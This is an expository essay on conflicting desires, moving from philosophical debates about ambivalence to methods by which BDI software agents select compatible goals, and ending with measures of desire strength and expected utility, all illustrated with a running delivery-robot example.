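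Feldman and Hazlett think this defence makes emotions look irrational. If we formed beliefs by counting only the evidence in favour, we would believe many things we shouldn't, so it is unclear why the same policy would be acceptable for desires. They also argue that Greenspan's account fits someone who wants to eat foie gras only while she manages not to think about the goose. It doesn't fit the person who is undecided about having a child, because he keeps all the considerations in mind and still wants both to have one and not to.

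The second objection seems unfair if Greenspan is saying only what makes a desire appropriate. A person with adequate reasons for wanting a child could want one appropriately while fully aware of the reasons against it. The first objection is harder to answer. Greenspan needs to explain why a desire, unlike a belief, can be appropriate regardless of the reasons against it.

Feldman and Hazlett offer an explanation. They think that desires have a standard to meet, as beliefs do, but that conflicting desires can both meet it:

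1. A state can be good in one respect while its opposite is good in another.
2. It is fitting to desire whatever is good in some respect.
3. So it is sometimes fitting to desire a state and also to desire its opposite.

The first premise means that a state and its opposite can each be good in some respect, not that both could be best. Having a child would be good because of the family life it would bring, and not having one would be good because of the freedom. But a claim isn't true in one respect and false in another. Contradictory beliefs must therefore include at least one that is incorrect, while contradictory desires may all be fitting.

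Feldman and Hazlett support the second premise with three cases they say it explains. We can criticize a sadist for wanting other people to suffer. We find it hard to understand Elizabeth Anscombe's man who wants a saucer of mud until we learn what good he sees in it. And someone can come to want krill oil because she believes it will be healthy.

An opponent could accept that family life and freedom are both good but deny that the person wants both to have a child and not to have one. Verdejo analyses some cases this way. Someone who likes the scent of a rose but dislikes its thorns wants the scent and wants there to be no thorns, and these desires do not contradict each other. But this analysis removes the conflict about having a child only if the person does not also want a child, which would be a strange thing to say about somebody who has longed for one for years.

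Feldman and Hazlett go further and claim that anyone who has only one of the two desires is insensitive to something good. This seems too strong. They accept that it is fitting to want to eat a poisoned éclair because it is delicious. Their claim then implies that someone who knew about the poison and had no desire to eat the éclair would be insensitive to something good, but most of us would think her attitude sensible. To show that inconsistent desires can be rational, they need only the weaker claim that it is acceptable to have both.

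### Being of two minds

On Feldman and Hazlett's definition, an ambivalent person wants something and also wants its opposite, without judging either to be better. The person offered the poisoned éclair may want to eat it, but she is not ambivalent, because she knows that it would be better not to. The same is true of a recovering addict who still craves a drug but judges it best not to take it. Someone who cannot decide whether to have a child may be ambivalent.

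They argue that it is often reasonable not to decide which is better. The two options may seem equally good, or a person may think that nothing could settle how much freedom is worth compared with family life. The question may also be too complicated to answer with the information she has. And having a child might change her values so much that she has no fixed standard for comparing the options. She will still have to act, but she could do so without deciding which option is better, even by tossing a coin.

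Harry Frankfurt is the best-known critic of ambivalence, which he defines more narrowly than having conflicting desires. Ventham and Coninx quote his two conditions. The desires must be opposed by their nature and not just because of circumstances, and both must belong to the person's own will. An addict's craving doesn't meet the second condition if he regards it as an alien force. Bratman's conflict doesn't meet the first, because it is due to circumstances. So Frankfurt's criticism applies to far fewer people than a ban on conflicting desires would.

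Frankfurt holds that ambivalent people lack a unified will. Whatever they do, they act against something they want and identify with, so none of their choices can fully express what they want. He compares this to contradicting oneself and calls it an illness of the will. To recover, a person has to become clear about which side she is on, though the opposing desire may remain just as strong. Frankfurt (2005) traces the problem to our ability to step back and examine ourselves, which can leave us distressed by what we see and unsure who we are.

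In reply, Justin Coates denies that ambivalence is like self-contradiction. As Ventham and Coninx explain his view, a person torn between two courses of action need not act badly, whereas anyone with contradictory beliefs must be wrong about something. This applies the point we started with to desires that matter deeply to the person who has them. Coates thus answers Frankfurt's comparison with self-contradiction, but not his claim that an ambivalent person's choices can't fully express her will.

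Feldman and Hazlett question whether taking a side would help. Suppose the person decides that she really wants a child and dismisses her other desire as a passing fear. She may still have that desire, but now it feels foreign to her, which could be worse than being undecided. Or suppose she is committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line. If she gives up one commitment to have a unified will, she betrays something that made her who she was. Her ambivalence expresses her values more accurately than a clear decision would.

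Frankfurt allows that ambivalence is sometimes reasonable or even wise, but he says it is never desirable for its own sake. Ventham and Coninx discuss people who want both to die and to live. Psychological research suggests that encouraging this ambivalence can sometimes help prevent suicide. A person with no desire to live might have a more unified will, but nobody would think her better off. Frankfurt could accept this and say that ambivalence is good in such cases only because of what it prevents.

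Another of their examples challenges him more directly. Aoife, an academic, wants to take a job in Italy and also wants to stay near her partner, family and friends. Her desires make her notice and imagine more about each life, so she better understands what she is choosing between. Ventham and Coninx argue that if she felt no pull towards one of these lives, she would fail to respond to something valuable. Her ambivalence is part of seeing her situation accurately. If she takes the job, she may still miss the people she left behind, and that would be a good reason to visit them often.

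## How can an agent select desires that it can pursue together?

Aoife may go on wanting both lives, but she still has to accept the job in Italy or turn it down. Any agent with conflicting desires is in a similar position. It can keep all of them but can't pursue them all, so it has to select its goals from among them. We can divide the selection into four steps:

1. Generate the desires that apply in the current situation.
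2. Set aside any that the agent believes it has already satisfied or cannot satisfy.
3. Find the conflicts among the rest.
4. Choose one compatible set as goals.

In the six-hour example, the robot has completed the first three steps. The parcel (A) takes four hours and is worth 7, while the sample (B), the greenhouse (C) and the floor (D) take three hours each and are worth 5, 4 and 3. The robot has time for A alone or for any two of the others. Its choice depends on its rule for the fourth step.

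| Rule | The robot's goals | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority by worth | A | No number of lesser desires outweighs a greater one |
| Greatest total worth | B and C, worth 9 | Worths are on a single scale and add up |
| Greatest number | B and C, B and D, or C and D | All desires count equally |

The last rule leaves three pairs tied, so the robot needs a way to choose among them. If it chooses at random, it may pick C and D, which together are worth no more than A.

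### Deciding which desires to consider

In *The role of goals in belief selection*, Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) assume that many desires are conditional. For example, the robot might want the greenhouse watered if the soil is dry. It must believe that the soil is dry before it has a desire that could become a goal.

Boella and colleagues mention that an agent may still not adopt a desire because it believes that it has already achieved the desire, that it cannot achieve it, or that a more important desire conflicts with it. If either of the first two beliefs is false, the agent discards a desire it could have satisfied.

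So it matters what an agent believes when the evidence is balanced. In Boella and colleagues' example, a politician wants to be re-elected. He believes that a liberal policy and government spending each reduce unemployment, and that lower unemployment would get him re-elected. Then someone he trusts convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He has to stop believing either that a liberal policy reduces unemployment or that lower unemployment wins elections, and he has no more evidence for one than for the other.

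They argue that the politician should keep the belief about elections. If it is true, he can increase spending and win, and if it is false, his attempt will fail but he could not have won anyway. This differs from wishful thinking. He would love his liberal economics to be correct, but that gives him no reason to believe it.

The argument works for a politician who cares only about re-election, because he loses nothing he values if an attempt fails, but it doesn't work for the robot. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the greenhouse pump works, and believes that it does because this keeps C as an option. If the pump is broken, the robot may waste three hours in which it could have cleaned the floor. An agent with several desires has to consider how a failed attempt at one would affect the others.

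Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, in *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, call the desires that reach this stage "candidate goals" and allow them to conflict. The goals an agent adopts must be consistent with one another, consistent with its beliefs, achievable together given its available plans and existing intentions, and reasonable. For example, if an office worker asks her software assistant to buy a laptop, and asks again the next day, the assistant could probably buy two. But she has more likely forgotten her first request, so the assistant should check with her.

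They also object to treating selection only as a filter that accepts some desires and rejects others. Suppose the assistant's user wants to attend a conference but has run out of travel money. She could shorten another trip, cancel the laptop or apply for a grant. A program that could only accept or reject the desire to attend would miss these options. Similarly, before the robot gives up on the parcel, it should find out whether a colleague could take it.

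### How a running program finds conflicts

Many programs skip the third step. Winikoff observes in *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* that most agent platforms provide no way to detect interactions between goals, so an agent may pursue conflicting goals at the same time and interfere with itself.

Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland (2002) pointed out in *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents* that Rao and Georgeff's logic requires goals to be consistent, but programs based on it typically stored no explicit desires or goals to check. Thangarajah and colleagues added an explicit representation for a simple class of desires and resolved conflicts by ranking sets of goals. In their experiments, keeping goals consistent did not add significant overhead.

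This is encouraging, but it concerns a class of desires that is easy to check. The conflict between the robot's desires is harder to detect because their descriptions do not contradict each other. For example, the parcel can be at the clinic while the sample is in the laboratory. A program has to examine the plans for achieving these desires to find the conflict.

A goal-plan tree shows how an agent could achieve a goal. The goal is at the top, with the alternative plans for it below, and below each plan are its subgoals, which have plans of their own. At each point in the tree, a program can summarize what the plans below might use or change. *Avoiding Resource Conflicts in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Winikoff and colleagues, 2002) applies this idea to conflicts over resources. *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff,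 2003) applies it to plans that interfere with each other.

Suppose the robot can water the greenhouse with a drip line, which uses 20 litres, or with a hose, which uses 40. It can mop the floor with 10 litres or with 15. The two goals together need between 30 and 55 litres. We can compare this range with the water in the tank:

- With 60 litres, there is no conflict, whichever plans the robot uses.
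- With 50 litres, there is a potential conflict. The robot can achieve both goals unless it uses the hose and the wetter mop.
- With 25 litres, there is a definite conflict. The robot can achieve either goal but not both.

The program adds up the needs of the subgoals within each plan and records the lowest and highest totals among the alternative plans. It therefore doesn't have to compare every plan for one goal with every plan for the other.

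An agent that compares ranges can miss a conflict when a goal needs more than one resource. Suppose the drip line takes three hours and the hose takes one. The lowest figures for watering are then 20 litres, from the drip line, and one hour, from the hose. A robot with 25 litres and two hours seems to have enough of both, but neither plan would work because the drip line takes too long and the hose uses too much water.

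Water is consumable, but a cart is reusable, so two deliveries can share one if they take turns. The program therefore also has to consider when each plan needs the cart. Order also matters when one plan's effects interfere with another plan. If mopping leaves the corridor wet and the robot needs it dry to carry the parcel, it should deliver the parcel first. Thangarajah and colleagues note that an agent can often resolve a resource conflict by rescheduling instead of giving up a goal. Rescheduling does not help when the robot has 13 hours of work to do in six hours.

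The summaries can become very large as an agent takes on more goals and plans. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) mentions an alternative that avoids the summaries by turning the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as the agent completes steps. To test a new goal, the program checks whether some sequence of moves achieves it along with the existing goals. The paper also notes that earlier experiments tested the different types of reasoning separately, which leaves open how well they work together.

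An agent that plans each goal carefully can still end up with plans that conflict. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, give the example of CANPLAN, an agent language in which a program can search for a complete way to carry out a plan before starting it. Two such searches may each succeed even though the agent can't carry out both of the solutions they find.

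### Strict priority

Khan and Lespérance propose a simple selection rule. They call desires "prioritized goals" and call the selected ones "chosen goals", which they treat as intentions. The agent ranks all its desires and works down the list:

```
goals = none
for each desire, from most to least important:
    if the agent could satisfy it along with all the current goals:
        add it to the goals
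    otherwise:
        leave it inactive
```

In one logic, the agent starts with every course of events that is possible as far as it knows. It keeps only those that satisfy its most important desire, then narrows them further with each of its other desires in order of importance. If none of the remaining courses of events satisfies a desire, the agent skips that desire. Because the agent checks each desire against all those already selected, it also finds conflicts among three or more desires.

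If the robot ranks its desires by worth, it selects A and has two hours left, which is not enough for anything else. If it then learns that the clinic has closed, making A impossible, it goes through the list again and selects B and C, which leaves no time for D. It can reconsider B and C because inactive desires stay on the list.

In Khan and Lespérance' own example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with being rich and also with being happy, so she chooses to be rich and happy. Then she goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich. The PhD is next on her list, so she pursues it and gives up on happiness, although she still wants to be happy and still could be. (Whether an agent should abandon a goal this readily depends on how committed it is.)

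Khan and Lespérance say that such an agent maximizes its utility. If a set's utility is the sum of its desires' worths, the rule guarantees maximum utility only when each desire is worth at least as much as all the lower-ranked ones combined, as with worths of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The robot's worths are 7, 5, 4 and 3, so it gets a total of 7 when it could have had 9. Strict priority is more suitable when we don't want to trade one desire for any number of others. For example, a designer might rank "nobody gets hurt" first because they wouldn't accept an injury in exchange for any number of clean floors.

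A similar issue affects some principles for selecting goals that da Costa Pereira and colleagues proposed, and that Khan and Lespérance discuss and broadly accept. Under one principle, the selected set should be at least as good as any other feasible set. Under another, a new desire should replace the goals it conflicts with if the agent prefers it to each of them. Suppose the robot has selected B and C, and then acquires the desire for A. It prefers A to each of them, so under the second principle it should drop both and deliver the parcel. But if we judge sets by total worth, this reduces the total from 9 to 7 and violates the first principle. The principles are compatible only if the ranking of sets gives priority to the most important desire.

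Strict priority also requires a complete ranking. Khan and Lespérance criticize Shapiro and Brewka's earlier framework, which allows ties. When two tied goals conflict, that framework can favor one now and the other a moment later, so an agent's goals may change even though nothing relevant has happened. A fixed tie-break would prevent this in a robot, but it works less well for the person who wants a child and also wants not to have one. She doesn't regard the two desires as tied, and ranking either above the other would also misrepresent her.

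### Ranking kinds of attitude

Instead of ranking individual desires, a designer can rank whole kinds of attitude. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, do this for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each attitude is a set of rules, such as "if I go to the conference, I must not spend too much". The program works as follows:

1. Start with what the agent has observed.
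2. Apply belief rules until they add nothing new.
3. Apply one rule from the next kind of attitude, provided that it does not contradict anything so far, and return to step 2 to work out the consequences.
4. When no rule of that kind applies, move on to the next kind.

Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent that let its desires override its beliefs would be a wishful thinker. They call an agent "social" if its obligations override its desires and "selfish" if its desires override its obligations. A "stable" agent lets its existing intentions override both.

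In one of their examples, I intend to go to a conference, and I know that a secretary has booked me an expensive flight. I am obliged not to spend too much on the trip, but I want a good hotel. If obligations come before desires, the program applies the spending rule and returns to my beliefs, which imply that I need a cheap hotel. This blocks my desire for a good one. If desires come first, I get the good hotel.

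Suppose that watering the greenhouse (C) is the robot's duty and the other three states are only desires. A social robot selects C first, which leaves time for B or D but not for A. A selfish robot selects either A or both B and D, and neither choice leaves time for C.

When all four are desires, ranking kinds of attitude cannot decide between them. Broersen and colleagues propose either giving every rule its own rank, which amounts to strict priority, or building every possible extension (a set of conclusions in Thomason's sense) and then selecting one. They suggest selecting at random, taking the extension with the most desires, or taking the one that overlaps most with the others, and acknowledge that all their suggestions have drawbacks. For the robot, either of the last two methods would exclude A and leave the three pairs tied. Their prototype resolves conflicts between rules of the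 same kind by the order in which the programmer wrote them, although it can go back and try alternatives.

They build complete extensions because a choice can create new obligations. In an example they take from Dignum and colleagues, Al is obliged to do a task for Bob and an incompatible task for Chris. If he decides against Bob's task, he also has to tell Bob. Even if the task is trivial, Al would seem unreliable if he said nothing. A program that compared only the two tasks would miss the obligation to tell Bob. The robot could make the same mistake if leaving the parcel behind meant spending half an hour notifying the clinic. B and C would then take six and a half hours in total and would no longer fit.

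### Weights and degrees

Solving a constraint optimization problem means finding the best choice that satisfies certain constraints. A solution must satisfy every hard constraint but may violate soft constraints for a penalty. The robot's six-hour limit is a hard constraint. If the robot maximizes total worth within that limit, it compares 7 for A, 9 for B and C, 8 for B and D, and 7 for C and D, and selects B and C.

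Thangarajah and colleagues apply this method to an agent's whole state of mind. The agent's options include adopting, rejecting, suspending, modifying and dropping goals. In their main example, an assistant has almost finished buying a laptop and is partway through arranging a conference trip. Its user then asks it to arrange a second trip, which she cannot afford. She gives this request a high priority and forbids the assistant to drop anything it is already doing. The best solution is to shorten the first trip and apply for a travel grant. Once the grant comes through, the assistant can adopt the second trip as a goal.

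The method is flexible, but its results depend on how the designer combines the numbers. Thangarajah and colleagues score soft constraints by the worst violation and goals by adding their weights. We can try both rules on the robot by giving each satisfied desire a score of 1 and each unsatisfied one a score of 1 minus a tenth of its worth.

| Robot's goals | Worst score | Total worth | Worst score plus total worth | Worst score plus a tenth of total worth |
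|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 (for missing B) | 7 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| B and C | 0.3 (for missing A) | 9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |

A is better if we compare the options by their worst score, but B and C are better if we compare them by total worth or by the sum of the two scores. If we divide the worths by ten before adding, the options tie, even though we have learned nothing new about the parcel or the sample. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that no way of combining several criteria has all the properties we would want.

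Designers who don't trust their numbers enough to add them could use a rule based on da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's degrees of possibility and desire:

1. Set a minimum degree of possibility.
2. Among the sets of desires that reach it, choose the most desirable.
3. If no set reaches it, lower the minimum and try again.

Suppose the robot desires A to degree 0.7, B to 0.5, C to 0.4 and D to 0.3. In this model, a world is at least as desirable as the strongest desire it satisfies. If we assume nothing further, delivering the parcel (A) has desirability 0.7, while B and C together have only 0.5, so the robot selects A.

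This rule treats the degrees as a ranking and never adds them. It suits a designer who knows that the parcel matters more than the sample but not how much more. However, it ignores lesser desires once a greater one is satisfied. If A were impossible, the robot would have no reason to prefer B and C to B and D, or even to B alone. The minimum degree of possibility matters only when success is uncertain. For example, if the path to the clinic might be blocked, a cautious robot could exclude A and choose a set that includes B.

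### Inhibition and argument

Jadex, a platform for building BDI agents, lets a programmer settle conflicts in advance. A Jadex goal can be active, suspended or an "option". Braubach and Pokahr explain that an option is a goal the agent has decided not to pursue for now, perhaps because something else is more important. A goal is suspended when the conditions for pursuing it do not hold. The agent looks for plans only for its active goals, so only those are goals in this report's sense.

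The programmer can link two goals so that one inhibits the other, which means the second cannot be active while the first is. If A inhibits B, C and D, the robot delivers the parcel and keeps the other three goals as options. This is fast because the program only has to look up the links.

But links between pairs cannot represent the conflict among B, C and D. The programmer could make B inhibit D, but the robot would then be unable to pursue B and D together when nobody wants the greenhouse watered, even though it has time for both. Unconditional links work best where two goals always conflict. For example, a robot that can't work while plugged in could have its recharging goal inhibit all the others.

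Argumentation methods also represent conflicts as links, but they include the reasons for each desire. An argument might consist of a desire, the beliefs that support it and a plan for satisfying it. Two arguments attack each other if their plans are incompatible. The agent looks for a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together attack every argument outside the set.

If attacks hold only between pairs, the robot could again accept all of B, C and D. Allowing joint attacks solves this, because B and C can then together attack D, B and D can attack C, and C and D can attack B. The acceptable sets are then the four maximal compatible sets, and the robot needs a further preference to choose among them.

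The advantage of argumentation is that the agent can reject a desire because the reason for it was bad. Suppose the robot wants the greenhouse watered because it believes the soil is dry. If the gardener's log shows that she watered it this morning, that is an argument against the belief. The robot can then drop the desire without weighing it against other desires.

### When there are too many desires to compare

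With four desires, the robot can check every set. But each additional desire doubles the number of sets, and each desire may have several plans. With ten desires and three plans for each, an agent has 59,049 ways to pursue all ten, not counting the different orders in which it could carry out the plans.

Choosing the desires with the greatest total worth within a time limit is a knapsack problem, in which we fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable combination of items. No known method solves every such problem quickly as the number of items grows. One shortcut is to take the desires with the highest worth per hour first. For the robot, this selects A (1.75 per hour), which leaves no time for anything else, so it misses the best choice. Strict priority is also quick, since it checks each desire once, but it isn't designed to maximize total worth.

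If every job takes a fixed number of whole hours, we can build a table instead of checking every set of desires. Each row adds one more desire to those the robot may choose from, and each column stands for a number of hours. Each entry gives the greatest total worth the robot can get from those desires in that many hours.

| Desires available | 3 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
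| A | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A and B | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A, B and C | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| A, B, C and D | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

To fill in an entry, we compare the best value without the new desire to the best value with it. For example, when C becomes available and the robot has six hours, leaving C out gives 7, the entry above. Including C gives 4, plus 5 for the best use of the other three hours, so the new entry is 9. With twenty desires and a six-hour limit, the table would have 120 entries, while there are more than a million possible sets of desires.

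The table works only if each job takes the same time whatever else the robot does. If the laboratory is on the way to the clinic, the robot saves time by doing both deliveries in one trip. It then has to plan how to satisfy a set of desires before it can know how long they will take.

Oversubscription planning deals with this problem by allowing some goals to go unmet. An ordinary planner looks for a plan that achieves every goal it receives, so it would find no plan for the robot's four desires. An oversubscription planner takes the worth of each desired state and a limit on time or cost, and searches for the plan with the greatest total worth within that limit. Some versions have no fixed limit and instead subtract the plan's cost from its worth. The planner therefore selects the goals and works out how to achieve them in a single search.

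The planner can save time by using optimistic estimates to rule out whole groups of plans. Suppose it first considers plans that leave out A, and finds that B and C fill the six hours and are worth 9. It then considers plans that include A, which leave two hours. It estimates their value as if the robot could do two thirds of B in that time for two thirds of its worth, which gives a total of about 10.3. This is more than 9, so the planner has to look further, and it finds that nothing fits into the two hours. If A were worth only 5, the estimate would be about 8.3, and the planner could reject every plan that includes A without examining them.

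For larger problems, planners often get their optimistic estimates by ignoring the harmful side effects of actions. The search can still take too long, but the robot can stop it at any point and use the best plan it has found.

We do not know how well this kind of search would work inside a BDI agent that has to react quickly. Thangarajah and colleagues do not specify how to solve their constraint problems, and say that experiments are needed to find out whether solving them would be practical for an agent. Their agent first considers whether deliberating about its goals is likely to be worthwhile.

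### Learned components and adoption filters

Machine learning might make selection faster, but researchers have rarely used it for this purpose. Of the 98 papers in Agiollo and Omicini's survey, 62 concern planning. Only three use machine learning to filter intentions, and none uses it to generate the options an agent chooses from. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers have avoided using it for this step because the step needs to be reliable, and a language model may produce options that are irrelevant or impossible.

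One of the three, DECKARD, uses a language model to break a goal into subgoals, then checks and refines them through reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The other two are versions of a conversational agent that uses neural networks to select its intentions. Agiollo and Omicini note that all three filter implicitly, as part of a larger process, which makes it hard to check what the agent rejected and why.

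Agiollo and Omicini propose representing desires as lists of numbers, so that a program could quickly detect conflicts by measuring how far apart the lists are. This may help when desires conflict in meaning, but it seems less promising for the robot, because a description of a clean floor doesn't state that cleaning it takes three hours. They also suggest combining a learned component with an explicit check, which suits the robot better. A learned model could estimate how long each job will take, and simple arithmetic could then determine which jobs fit in the time available.

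*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an adoption filter, an explicit check that a candidate goal must pass before it becomes an intention. Examples include feasibility checks and human approval. A generative model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding program accepts or rejects them by explicit rules.

A filter that examined each goal separately would approve all four of the robot's desires, since each takes less than six hours. The filter has to compare a new goal with those the robot has already adopted, but then the order in which requests arrive affects the result. If the first two requests are for a clean floor and a watered greenhouse, the robot adopts D and C and has to refuse later requests for the parcel and the sample. Human approval might not help, because a supervisor who sees only the request for a clean floor has no reason to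 refuse it. The system should also show her what else the robot could do with the time.

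## How should the strength of a desire and the chance of success count?

Several of the selection rules depend on the robot's worth figures: 7 for the parcel (A), 5 for the sample (B), 4 for the greenhouse (C) and 3 for the floor (D). A designer can set such numbers for a robot, but for a person, or for a program that has to learn what its owner wants, we need to know what the numbers measure.

### What makes one desire stronger than another?

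According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one desire is typically said to be stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it rather than on the other when all else is equal and the agent believes that a different action would satisfy each desire and that it cannot satisfy both. Suppose the robot has four hours left, enough for the parcel or the sample but not both. If it would take the parcel, its desire for A is stronger. The condition "all else is equal" excludes cases where the robot picks up the sample only because it is nearby.

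*Dimensions of Desire* (2008), a philosophical blog post, argues that the common claim that everyone acts on their strongest desire is either trivial or false. If "strongest" means whichever desire wins, saying that Nora made tea because she wanted tea most adds nothing to saying that she made tea. If it means the desire people feel most intensely, the claim is false because people sometimes resist temptation, and if it means the end they most endorse, the claim is false because they sometimes give in to desires they disapprove of.

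One reader replied that physicists treat their laws similarly. When the known forces don't explain an object's acceleration, physicists look for another force and keep the law. The post's author answered that the law of motion has far more support than any single measurement against it. The claim about desires would need to yield predictions that don't follow from the weaker claim that desires have some power to motivate.

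Economists face the same objection when they define preferences by choices, an approach called revealed preference. Ken Binmore, who defends it, accepts that Pandora does not choose *b* over *a* because she prefers *b*. We say that she prefers *b* because she chooses it. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, sets out the objection as follows:

1. Revealed preferences are dispositions to behave in certain ways.
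2. Dispositions to behave cannot causally explain choices.
3. So revealed preferences cannot causally explain choices.

She rejects the second premise. On the theory of explanation she adopts, one thing explains another if changing the first would change the second. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two kinds live on a grid. Each agent moves if the share of its own kind in neighbouring cells falls below a threshold. When the two groups are about equal in size and share a threshold below one third, the agents end up in a random pattern. With a higher threshold, they end up segregated. The threshold is only a rule about when to move, but it helps explain both the moves and the pattern.

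This seems right, because a disposition covers many situations, so it is more than a label for one choice. If the robot would choose the parcel over the sample wherever they were stored, that disposition explains why it left with the parcel today and rules out the explanation that the parcel was closer. But we don't know why the robot has the disposition. The designer may have given the parcel a high worth, or a fault may make the robot grab any box it sees.

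A person's disposition to act can also change while her desire apparently stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who is more inclined to act for her child's welfare when she is wide awake than when she is sleepy, though she presumably wants her child to do well just as much when she is tired. Severe depression can also leave people unmotivated to pursue things they still want very much.

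### Feeling, goodness and learning

Each rival theory of desire suggests its own measure of strength. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman compares several of these measures and finds that each captures something about strength but none covers every case.

A person's beliefs can change how intensely they feel a desire without changing how strong it is, so felt intensity may be a poor measure of strength. Burdman wants to see his daughter again more than almost anything, but he hardly feels this desire while he is writing and expects to see her soon. If he thought he might never see her again, he would be desperate, though he would not want to see her any more than he does now. Similarly, smokers report stronger cravings when experimenters lead them to expect a chance to smoke soon.

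We could also measure a desire's strength by how pleased the person would be to get what she wants, or how upset she would be to miss it. Someone who claims not to care about a promotion may discover from her delight at getting it that she wanted it badly. But a depressed friend may want your work to go well and be unable to feel joy when it does.

If desiring something involves seeing it as good, then desiring it more strongly might involve being more confident that it is good, or seeing it as better. This account is a poor fit for a person who thinks he is worthless and wants bad things to happen to him. It is also hard to apply to infants and animals, which seem to have desires of different strengths but may not judge anything to be good.

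On the learning-based theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, so a stronger desire is one whose satisfaction would do more to reinforce what the agent has just done. A desire's strength can therefore stay the same while mood and tiredness change the agent's behaviour. Burdman objects that this is only one of the things we mean by strength, and that if the theory is right, we may never consciously experience our desires.

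Burdman also measures a desire's strength by how long it persists and how often it returns. An athlete may still want to compete after years of strict diets and training. A teenager who wants an electric guitar may think about it several times a day. Burdman suggests that cravings in addiction may be hard to resist mainly because they recur so often, since people can usually resist any single one.

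Burdman concludes that no measure of a desire's strength is privileged and that we should choose one to suit our purpose. An agent's dispositions are the obvious choice for predicting what it will do, but they are a poor guide to what it should do. A man who is trying to stop smoking may be strongly disposed to buy cigarettes, and a program that learned his desires from his purchases would help him buy more. To advise him, we need to know how much each outcome matters to him on reflection, which his behaviour may not reveal.

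### Preferences over whole outcomes

Decision theorists mostly start from an agent's preferences rather than from separate desires. Dietrich and List explain in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* that standard economic theory represents preferences by a ranking of outcomes or by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

An outcome here includes everything the agent cares about. For the robot, one outcome is that the sample is in the laboratory and the floor is clean, while the parcel is still in the storeroom and the greenhouse is dry. Each of the four desired states either comes about or does not, so there are 16 outcomes. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the worths of the desired states it contains, so the worth figures make it unnecessary to list all 16 utilities separately.

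A ranking of the four states does not determine these figures. The numbers 7, 5, 4 and 3 put the states in the same order as 8, 4, 2 and 1, but B and C together are worth more than A in the first set and less in the second. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more information from preferences by including gambles. Suppose the parcel, A, is worth 7 and achieving nothing is worth 0. We offer the robot a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives it A with some probability and otherwise nothing. If it is indifferent when the probability is 5/7, B is worth 5. The method requires that the agent can compare any two options (completeness), never ranks options in a circle (transitivity), and is reasonably consistent in how it ranks gambles.

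Where we set zero matters when we add worths. Adding 10 to the utility of every whole outcome would change no choice. But A is tied at 7 with C and D together, and adding 10 to the worth of each desired state would raise A to 17 and the pair to 27, because the pair contains two states.

### Taking the chance of success into account

An agent that is uncertain about the results of its actions can choose the action with the greatest expected utility:

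EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that outcome o occurs if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. We multiply the two for each possible outcome and add the results.

Suppose the greenhouse pump is unreliable, so an attempt to water the greenhouse succeeds only half the time. The robot learns whether the attempt worked only after three hours, when it is too late to do something else. C is still worth 4 if it is achieved, but an attempt at it has an expected worth of 2.

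| Robot's goals | Worth if everything succeeds | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B and C | 9 | 5 + (½ × 4) = 7 |
| B and D | 8 | 8 |
| C and D | 7 | (½ × 4) + 3 = 5 |

The robot should now choose the sample and the floor, although its desire for a watered greenhouse is as strong as before and still stronger than its desire for a clean floor. If the pump worked with probability p, the sample and the greenhouse (B and C) would have an expected worth of 5 + 4p. This exceeds the 8 for the sample and the floor only when p is greater than 3/4.

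We can also calculate how much the robot would gain from knowing whether the pump works. If a colleague could tell it by radio, it would choose B and C, worth 9, if the pump worked, and B and D, worth 8, if it didn't. Each case is equally likely, so the expected worth is 8.5, which is 0.5 more than without the call. The robot should therefore be willing to give up anything worth less than 0.5 to find out.

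What counts is how much the robot's action raises the chance of the desired state, which may differ from the chance that the action succeeds. Suppose that the pump is reliable, but that if the robot does not water the greenhouse, there is an even chance that the gardener will. The robot's work then adds only half of 4. Including the gardener's possible contribution, the expected worths are 9 for A, 9 for B and C, 10 for B and D, and 7 for C and D. Each is 2 higher than in the table, so the robot should again choose B and D. (The gardener's help would count for nothing if the robot had an action-desire to do the watering.)

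A robot that acts only once gets either 9 or 5 from B and C, never the expected 7, so a skeptic might ask why it should care about the average. A decision theorist can answer that the utilities come from the robot's choices between gambles, so they already reflect its willingness to take risks. A designer who made the numbers up can't give that answer. If the worths measure only how much good each state would do, we need a further reason to maximize their average rather than, for example, the worst result.

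### When adding worths misleads

If a list of desires includes both an end and a means to it, adding their values can count the same benefit twice. Suppose the robot wants a clean floor only because it wants the station to pass an inspection. If its list includes "the floor is clean", worth 3, and "the station passes the inspection", also worth 3, a program that adds them will count 6 for cleaning the floor. With a reliable pump, it will then give B and D a total of 11 and choose them over B and C, worth 9. But the benefit of a clean floor should be counted only once, which reduces the total for B and D to 8, so the robot should have chosen B and C.

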